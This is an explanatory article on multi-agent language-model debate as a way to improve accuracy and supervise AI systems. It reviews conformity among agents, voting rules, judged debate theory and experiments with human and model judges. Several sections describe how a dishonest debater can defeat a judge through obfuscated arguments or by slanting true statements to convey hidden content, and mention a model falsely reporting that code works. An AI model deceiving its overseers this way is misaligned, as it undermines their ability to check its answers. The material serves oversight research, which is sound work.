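| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% |

At these rates, debate would improve Qwen's answers to GSM-Hard problems if fewer than 73% of them were right beforehand. On the same problems, Ministral changed right answers to wrong ones so often that debate would lower its accuracy almost regardless of how many answers were right at the start. These break-even figures are only rough guides, because the rates would change on easier or harder questions.

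*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents that are mostly right would show this pattern even if they were equally likely to abandon a right answer and to correct a wrong one, because they start with more right answers. The paper's comparison of votes before and after debate is better evidence of debate's effect. The study combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten groups of three and tested each group on three benchmarks. In 21 of the 30 cases, the group's vote was less accurate after two rounds of debate than before. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups.

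### Agreement before and after discussion

Debate can also make the final vote worse even when no agent becomes less accurate on average. Suppose a question has two possible answers and five independent agents are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 68% of the time. If the agents instead talk and all copy one agent picked at random, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 60% because it is right only when the copied agent is.

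Unanimous answers lose even more of their value. Five independent agents would all agree on about 9% of such questions, and 88% of those unanimous answers would be right. After the copying, the agents agree on every question, but only 60% of their answers are right. Agreement reached after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement reached before it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna observed something like this when they compared debate with a control in which the ten agents revised their answers without seeing one another's. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen agents gave the most common answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but the group's accuracy was lower, at 60.7% compared with 66.7%. With Llama on GSM-Hard, agreement rose from 46.5% to 67.6%, but accuracy was no better.

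Anyone who runs a debate should therefore keep the first answers, because the measures of disagreement from the previous section, such as vote entropy, are meant for them. The same measures calculated after a few rounds of reading mostly show how readily the agents switch to one another's answers.

### How agents lose right answers

An agent may abandon a right answer because a wrong argument persuades it, because it conforms to the other agents, or because a long prompt distracts it. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to separate these causes with a second control, in which each agent read other agents' reasoning about different problems. All the figures below come from a vote of ten agents after the third round.

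| Model and test | After debate | After reading unrelated reasoning | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

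Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as revising alone and never did better, although the differences in performance for Llama could be chance. Qwen benefited more from reading reasoning about a different problem than from reading reasoning about the one it was answering. On GSM-Hard, Ministral lost 28 points compared with revising alone. Unrelated text alone accounts for 17 of those points, so much of the damage probably came from the longer prompt rather than the other agents' arguments. These results show what other agents' answers add to revision, but not whether revision is better than a plain vote of the first answers.

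Other experiments point more directly to *conformity*, the tendency of an agent to adopt others' answers for the sake of agreement. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else had given it, and less likely the more agents agreed with them. This can be reasonable, since an agent that can't check its answer has good reason to doubt it when two equally competent agents disagree. But it is harmful in a debate, which is supposed to let a lone right answer prevail. The researchers tried to prevent it by telling the agents they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. Losses didn't fall noticeably, and in many cases they increased.

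Arguments sometimes have little to do with why an agent changes its answer. In an exchange published by Zhang and colleagues, three agents were asked what feeling a person has when having fun. Two answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which reversed the majority even though none of them had introduced a new fact. The two that had chosen pleasure explained that laughter was a more direct expression of fun, and the third explained that pleasure was the broader concept.

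Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied conformity in larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. In debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, pairs of agents had failed to agree on the right answer after five rounds in 55% to 86% of cases, and groups of three in 27% to 52%. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement, so the percentages aren't rates of conformity.

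The researchers measured conformity by having GPT-5-mini score, from 0 to 100, how much each agent merely echoed the others. On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher scores gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of that correlation may come from the scoring, because an agent that drops a right answer for another agent's wrong one will usually have a weak reason for it, which can look like echoing.

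Conformity may nevertheless be the smaller problem. Li and colleagues hand-sorted 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In 17, a right answer had come up but the final step didn't select it. In the other 18, either a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate degenerated into repetition or badly formatted answers.

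Agents that start with a shared error are likely to reinforce it. If several agents overlook the same condition in a problem, each one takes the others' answers as confirmation. A vote would often have failed on such questions too, so not all of the 65 cases are errors caused by debate. In the others, no agent raised the objection needed to correct the shared error.

The 17 cases of failed selection are also less of a missed opportunity than they seem, because ten agents guessing at random on a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time. A right answer can therefore appear in a debate by chance. Lucky guesses must also explain some of the gap in Bertalanič and Fortuna's figures. On 69.3% of the MMLU-Hard questions, at least one Llama agent had the right answer after the last round, but the group chose it on 45.0%.

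Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters or GPT-4o-mini. A 2026 frontier model may be better at telling a sound objection from a confident mistake, which would raise its recovery rate and lower its loss rate. But it would also start with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose, so discussion would help only if its recovery rate were higher relative to its loss rate.

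### How the group decides

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of ending a debate among three agents, all running on Llama 3 8B. In four of them, the agents voted by casting one vote each, ranking the candidate answers, dividing up to 25 points among them, or approving as many as they liked. The other three ended the debate once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agreed.

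Consensus rules outscored voting rules by an average of 2.8 points on three tests of knowledge, but voting rules led by an average of 13.2 points on three tests of reasoning. That lead varied widely, from 0.2 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, to 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and 26.4 on MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries. Groups that voted had to talk for three rounds first, while groups that needed consensus stopped after 1.4 rounds on average, so some of the difference may come from stopping early rather than from the rule itself.

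Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve of every candidate. A rule that forces each agent to choose avoids this.

In the same study, accuracy on StrategyQA rose slightly as the researchers added agents and fell slightly as they added rounds. Li and colleagues similarly found that going from two agents to six raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 53.4% to 56.6%, with some ups and downs in between, while more rounds brought no steady gain. An extra round mainly gives the agents another chance to copy one another, without the new first answer that an extra agent brings.

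The first answers are useful in this way only if they are independent. In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard setup, agents spoke in turn, so the second agent read the first agent's answer before giving its own. Requiring every agent to write a draft alone before the discussion improved results by up to 3.3%.

### Mixed models, roles and rules that protect answers

Combining different models is the most promising way to improve a debate, because it makes it more likely that at least one model will detect an error. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent had to write. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixed debates averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for those using only Llama. The other three methods they tested also scored higher with mixed models than the average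 of their two single-model versions.

The researchers also note that mixed debate beat step-by-step answers, but they compare it with the two models' average of 72.5%. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, averaged 77.0% with single step-by-step answers, slightly more than the best mixed debate, so a person with access to both models would have done as well by asking GPT-4o-mini once.

Mixed groups in other studies follow the same pattern. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, debate raised the MMLU score of a group with one copy each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral by 5.6 points to 63.4%, one of the largest improvements in the study, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Li and colleagues found that mixed teams usually scored between the worst and best single-model teams. Debate between unequal models can improve the weaker ones' answers, as in the urn example, but someone who already knows which model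 is strongest on their kind of question gains little from it. Mixing makes more sense when the models are about equally good.

Roles give copies of one model different perspectives. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer professional medicine questions in roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. The best debate setting scored 84.2% and a vote of the same agents scored 82.4%, a difference of about five questions. On GSM8K, with a different set of roles, debate scored at most 89.0% and the vote scored 93.7%.

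Yao and colleagues used roles to control conformity, with eight sets of instructions ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Groups of peacemakers tended to do worst, and many of the best combinations included both types. The effects were small. On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their roles, below the 85.5% that a single agent scored without debate.

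Changing the rules of revision helped more. Choi and colleagues tried two rules. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. Both raised Qwen's average in two-round decentralized debates from about 73% to 76%. About three quarters of the gain came from arithmetic, where ordinary debate had done badly, and most of the rest came from GSM8K. Both rules pull the agents back toward the original vote, which was still slightly better at 76.9%.

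The researchers also tested a rule that uses the answer key, under which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. With five rounds of sparse debate, this raised Qwen's average to 83.6%, well above the vote. The agents therefore do find right answers that the first vote missed, though the rule also counts lucky guesses, which are common when a question has few options. Without an answer key, the group would need another way to tell which changes to keep, and counting the agents' votes isn't enough.

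## Letting two sides argue before a judge

When models revise their answers after reading one another's, a vote can't show which changes to keep. In judged debate, a judge weighs the arguments and decides. This can only help if good arguments tend to beat bad ones. The original case for debate, made by Irving and colleagues, rests on a claim of this kind, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

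### Why a lie should be hard to defend

In the proposed debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

The first example in "AI safety via debate" is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference may have changed with each statement, so even if the judge feels able to decide, the debate continues until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

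If each agent uses its best argument and Alice's best objection to Bali fails, the judge can assume that her weaker objections would have failed too. A short exchange can therefore replace a very long list of considerations, such as beaches and prices, which neither agent compares here.

The same narrowing lets a judge check a claim that is too large to check directly. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. In a small invented version, Alice claims there are 173 primes among the numbers from 0 to 1,023, although the true count is 172. Bob disputes this, so Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is also false. Bob points out a false one, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

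| Alice's disputed claim | Her count for the first half | Her count for the second half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 has 173 primes | 97 | 76 | Second half |
| 512–1,023 has 76 | 38 | 38 | Second half |
| 768–1,023 has 38 | 19 | 19 | Second half |
| … | | | |
| 1,000–1,001 has 1 | 0 | 1 | Second half |

After ten splits, Alice and Bob disagree only about whether 1,001 is prime. It is 7 × 11 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge has checked ten sums and one number instead of 1,024 numbers, and a range of a billion would take only 30 splits. If Alice had claimed 172, she could have given the true count for every half, and the judge's final check would have confirmed her count whichever halves Bob disputed.

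Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a program H that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. If one agent proposes a solution x to a question q and the judge checks it, the judge can settle problems of the form "there is an x that H(q, x) accepts", a class called NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since neither people nor language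 models play perfectly.

### What the argument assumes

The judge doesn't need to know the answer, but must be able to judge the final statement correctly and confirm that each step follows from the one before. In the prime debate, checking the steps takes only addition, and if a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too. A claim such as "this contract is fair" is harder to divide, and the debaters may disagree about whether its parts settle the whole claim.

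The honest side must be able to find the flaw. Bob wins only if he knows which half is false, and in an obfuscated argument he wouldn't know. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) pointed out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer, so the central claim may hold for some kinds of questions and fail for others.

The evidence must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In their one experiment, agents argued about an image of a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. Debate over six pixels raised the accuracy of the judge, a simple classifier, from 59.4% to 88.9%. A language model can invent a quotation, so anyone using debate needs a way to check quotations against the source.

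Finally, the prime debate needs steps with definite answers, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on different days. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed for such judgments. At each step of a long computation, one debater states the probability of a particular result, and the other accepts it or stops the debate. If the second debater stops it, the judge samples that step many times and checks whether the stated probability was close enough. A debater defending a true claim can win at least two thirds of the time. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is at least 19 million even when K, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to small errors in the steps, is only 1. The result shows what is possible in principle and is no guide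 to how many people to ask.

Holland and colleagues add that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements the judge hears. A debater can slant its statements within the permitted error to convey something unrelated to the question and still win. The judge may then reach the right verdict but form a biased view of other matters.

### Choosing the rules

A debate's designer can assign the positions, as Carro and colleagues did, or let the critic agree with the proposer, as Elasky and colleagues did. Assigned positions guarantee an objection, but models trained to be truthful may drift toward the same position in different words. Carro and colleagues therefore required each debater to keep to a consistent general stance.

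When the critic is free to choose its side, the judge can also learn from its agreement. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used a compromise in which the first debater chose its answer and the second had to oppose it. Assigning positions requires a second answer, which a person may already have if independent samples disagreed. If all the samples agreed, using a critic is easier than assigning positions.

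Debaters can speak in turn, as in the 2018 game, or simultaneously. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, because their previous work suggested that speaking second can sway the judge. They also presented every debate in both orders. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous speeches too, although their critic first read the proposer's answer.

The original rules required the judge to vote against any debater caught in a lie. That makes sense for perfect debaters, who would never need to lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the rule and let judges ask questions and request specific evidence. The more lenient approach suits language models better, because a model can make a careless mistake while defending the right answer.

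The choice of baseline can matter as much as the rules of the debate. If a judge always believes the consultant, the judge is only as accurate as the consultant. That accuracy is 50% if researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time, but 74% if the consultant defends its own answer and is right 74% of the time. Neither baseline measures how accurate the judge would be alone, which someone deciding whether to arrange a debate also needs to know.

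### When the judge couldn't see the source

The early experiments with people and language models mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. It beat consultancy, and according to Carro and colleagues' review, making the debaters more persuasive helped judges further.

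An invented example shows why it matters whether the judge can read the text. A story says that the butler took a letter, and the judge must decide who took it. If the judge can't read the story, a consultant assigned to blame the gardener can simply leave out the sentence about the butler. In a debate, the opponent quotes that sentence. If the judge can read the story, the quotation only saves the judge some searching.

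In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems, which contain everything the judge needs. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

A person who asks a model to summarize a 300-page report is much like the judge without the text, and a second model that quotes contrary passages could be very useful. For a proof or a program, the person already has all the relevant text, so the second model must help them understand it.

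### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues studied this second situation in May 2026. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each pairing, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge.

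They scored judges by *macro-F1*. For verdicts that an answer is right, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of right answers endorsed, FP the number of wrong answers endorsed and FN the number of right answers rejected. A second F1 score treats wrong answers as the ones to identify, so TP becomes the number of wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN swap places. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge who endorses everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because the second score is zero. A judge who endorses 74 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 86% and a macro-F1 of 0.77.

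The table gives each model's success rate at solving the problems alone and the change in macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. The last column compares a judge who saw the answer and the critic's first statement with one who saw only the answer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Debate compared with consultancy | Critic's first statement compared with answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
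| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where the experiment could have missed gains smaller than three to five points. The first figure, for the larger Qwen pairing, fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because consultancy improved and debate barely changed. The gains in those three pairings therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

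Debate helped mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. As a share of all verdicts, these mistakes fell from 16.0% under consultancy to 8.7% under debate for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. The share of right answers that judges rejected changed by less than three percentage points.

In the logic puzzles, a one-sided defence helped the judge recognize correct rules but also made incorrect rules more believable. When the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the proposed answer, it rejected right answers in 21.0% of cases and endorsed wrong ones in 16.0%. After the proposer explained its answer, these figures were 2.5% and 27.7%. Anyone who asks a model to explain an answer before deciding whether to accept it also risks being persuaded by a wrong one.

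Rebuttals had no measurable value. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of the questions. For the Claude pairing, using one critique instead of a full debate to check an existing answer roughly halved the cost, from about $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. Adding a second consultant did not help the way a critic did. On code, it made no detectable difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

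### What made the critic useful

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no real advantage. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. Two other facts don't explain the failures because they were true of every pairing: the debater solved more problems than the judge, and it was better at checking answers than at producing them.

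The judge must also check what the critic claims. The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, the judges had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% after reading a critique, when it mostly summarized the two sides' claims.

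One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected only sums below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the answer alone, it went back through the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic explained the 2n − 1 minimum, the judge rederived it, tested a new input and found the mistake.

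In the other problem, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when it should have printed 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. gpt-oss-20B then wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence. The judge could have found the error by tracing a few lines of code with that input.

These conditions are a plausible hypothesis based on five pairings. Both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show which one matters more. No person checked how reliably Claude Opus had classified the verdicts. Two of the three successes also came from logic puzzles, where the judges were far weaker solvers than the debaters.

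Using a stronger judge can provide much of the benefit of debate. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model as judge raised macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score under debate stayed at about 0.83, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Someone who can use the stronger model should probably have it judge the answer before arranging a debate for a weaker one.

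In the successful pairings, the judges who read a critique had a macro-F1 within three points of the critic's, so a person could have used the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. A judge is more valuable when the critic may be dishonest or careless, but these critics chose their own positions and had no instructions to mislead.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues studied judges who start with mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

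The researchers first asked each participant about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built supersonic aircraft, and kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. Because the initial beliefs were balanced, the researchers could fairly count changes in both directions, which they couldn't have done if most participants had started out wrong.

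Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 changing from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Yet their average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points among those who read a debate.

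Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, so the debate group started below chance and ended only a little above it. With 92 people, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the range includes 50%. The final difference from consultancy, about nine points, could also be due to chance. The changes of mind are better evidence. Because 54 of the 92 people started out wrong, about 59% of changes would have been improvements if people had changed their answers at random, but 83% were. Debate seems to have moved people toward the truth without making their verdicts reliable. Those who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement.

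A judge's confidence after a debate can help decide which verdicts to accept. Among people who had read a debate, including some from the group experiments, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

Model judges gave mixed results. This table shows how often they chose the true statement when researchers had not told them to hold a prior belief.

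| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the models already knew the relevant facts and had little to gain. All six were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so a person would have done better on these questions by asking one of the models directly. That advantage would disappear on questions whose answers the models didn't know.

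The researchers also told models to adopt a true or false general belief. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

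### Panels of judges after a debate

Several judges can read the same debate without talking to one another and then vote on the answer. Carro and colleagues afterwards put participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the plain vote, so the weighting may not have helped.

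The improvement from voting is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts. In the three experiments the groups came from, roughly 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would have a correct majority about 63% of the time. A panel can therefore improve accuracy modestly, but it doesn't help when the debate leaves most judges wrong.

Discussion among judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. In groups of people who talked after the debate, 63.0% of judges were right before the discussion and 62.2% were right afterwards. Asking judges for separate verdicts is simpler and avoids the conformity that arises when models read one another's answers.

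Model panels showed that conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold false beliefs, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When no consensus was required, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one in 17.7%. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed several models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The study doesn't show whether the different models or the personas caused the gain. Going from three judges to seven brought no significant gain in any arrangement.

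### Testing the critic and the judge beforehand

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on labelled questions before relying on debate. The tester collects answers from the model being checked, using questions like those they will ask later. They record the critic's verdict on each answer, the judge's verdict from the question and answer alone, and the judge's verdict after reading the critique. The two judging runs must be separate so that the first verdict doesn't influence the second. A human judge should use different questions for each run.

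Here are invented results for 200 answers, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong:

| | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 130 | 42 | 0.83 |
| Judge alone | 126 | 24 | 0.66 |
| Judge with critic | 129 | 40 | 0.81 |

The critic is much better than the judge alone, and the judge uses the critique. The judge alone endorses 162 answers, of which 36 (22%) are wrong. With the critic, it endorses 149, of which 20 (13%) are wrong. That error rate is still too high for the pharmacist checking doses, but she could use the critic to decide which answers to look up first.

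If the critic is no better than the judge alone, the person needs a different critic, preferably one that makes fewer of the same errors as the model being tested. More rounds of argument are unlikely to help. If the critic is better but the judge's results don't improve, the judge is the problem, and the person can replace it or use the critic's verdict directly.

A judge that repeats whatever the critic says can also produce a good result. To detect this, the person can attach made-up objections to some correct answers. A judge that checks claims should still accept most of those answers.

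The sample needs many wrong answers, because most of the critic's value shows up on those. Even with 120 logic puzzles, the 14-point gain for the Gemini pairing had a 95% interval of about 6 to 23 points, so a test of that size can confirm a large benefit but not a small one.

Mislabeled answers can distort a test of debate more than an ordinary accuracy test. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to make judges endorse 90% of the wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this to faulty task descriptions and tests. One description implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine, so a judge who endorsed a sensible program was marked wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Whoever runs such a test should reread the questions on which the critic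 and the answer key disagree before trusting the results.

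## How a plausible but wrong argument wins

Testing a critic and a judge on labelled questions shows how often wrong answers get past them, but not why. Suppose a model rewrites a shop's payment program and wrongly reports that the new program works. A failed test may show the critic that something is wrong, but the critic may still be unable to find the fault among thousands of lines. If the critic does trace the fault to an outdated software library, the judge may have no way to check which version the shop has installed. Even if the judge can check, it may accept the model's claim because the model's defence is longer and sounds more expert.

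A more careful judge would help when a wrong argument wins because its defence is polished, but not when the critic has nothing specific to point to.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about counting primes because he could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. In an obfuscated argument, he can't tell which part is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with another question about primes.

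Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them, and RSA encryption depends on that. Alice divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and Bob must choose one to challenge.

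If Bob can only guess which of Alice's ten claims is false, he has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it. Alice then splits the interval he chose into ten more. After three splits, the chance that Bob is still following the false claim is 1 in 1,000, and it would take about 300 splits to get down to single numbers. Once he picks an interval that Alice has described truthfully, everything she says about it afterward is also true, so the judge's final check supports her. Alice wins almost every time, even though both debaters know her answer is false.

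On this question the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but on most hard questions the judge has only the arguments. The judge can't simply believe Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose in the earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

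### Writing out every step

The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could find the factor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped that assumption. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge examines a fixed number of small steps, no matter how long the working is.

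The rules make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the judge examines only the step in dispute. Checking 100,000 small steps would be laborious, but Bob would never have to factor a huge number. Alice can no longer dismiss an interval in one sentence, because she would have to write out a division for every number in it, which no computer could finish.

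The 2023 paper's main example is a contract written by a model, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer could supervise the model's training by judging a few disputed sentences instead of reading every contract. After training, the debate would continue without a human judge, and the user would accept Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw.

The theorem covers only problems where a model can write out its full reasoning and people could judge that reasoning given enough time. In software, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Some expertise, such as a doctor's impression that a scan looks abnormal, may not break down into written reasoning at all.

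### Betting on the subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the debates short but has Bob, the estimator, give each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice, the prover, then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high. If she can't tell where he is wrong, she can't expect to gain from the bet.

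In one round with the 600-digit number, Bob knows from his quick test that it isn't prime, so he gives Alice's main claim a probability of 0. She presents her ten intervals. He knows that exactly one subclaim is false but not which, so he gives each a probability of 90%. Alice picks the seventh interval. To keep the example simple, the judge can settle this subclaim at once. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she wins 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points from Bob if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 points to him if it is false.

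| Bob's probability | Alice bets it is | Subclaim true (9 in 10) | Subclaim false (1 in 10) | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Too low | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 90% | Too high | −0.10 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 50% | Too low | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| 99% | Too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | +0.09 |

At 90%, Alice gains nothing on average from either bet. Any other probability would let her gain, so Bob can't just doubt everything. In a longer debate, Alice would split the seventh interval into ten and Bob would give each smaller subclaim a 99% probability, which again leaves her nothing to gain.

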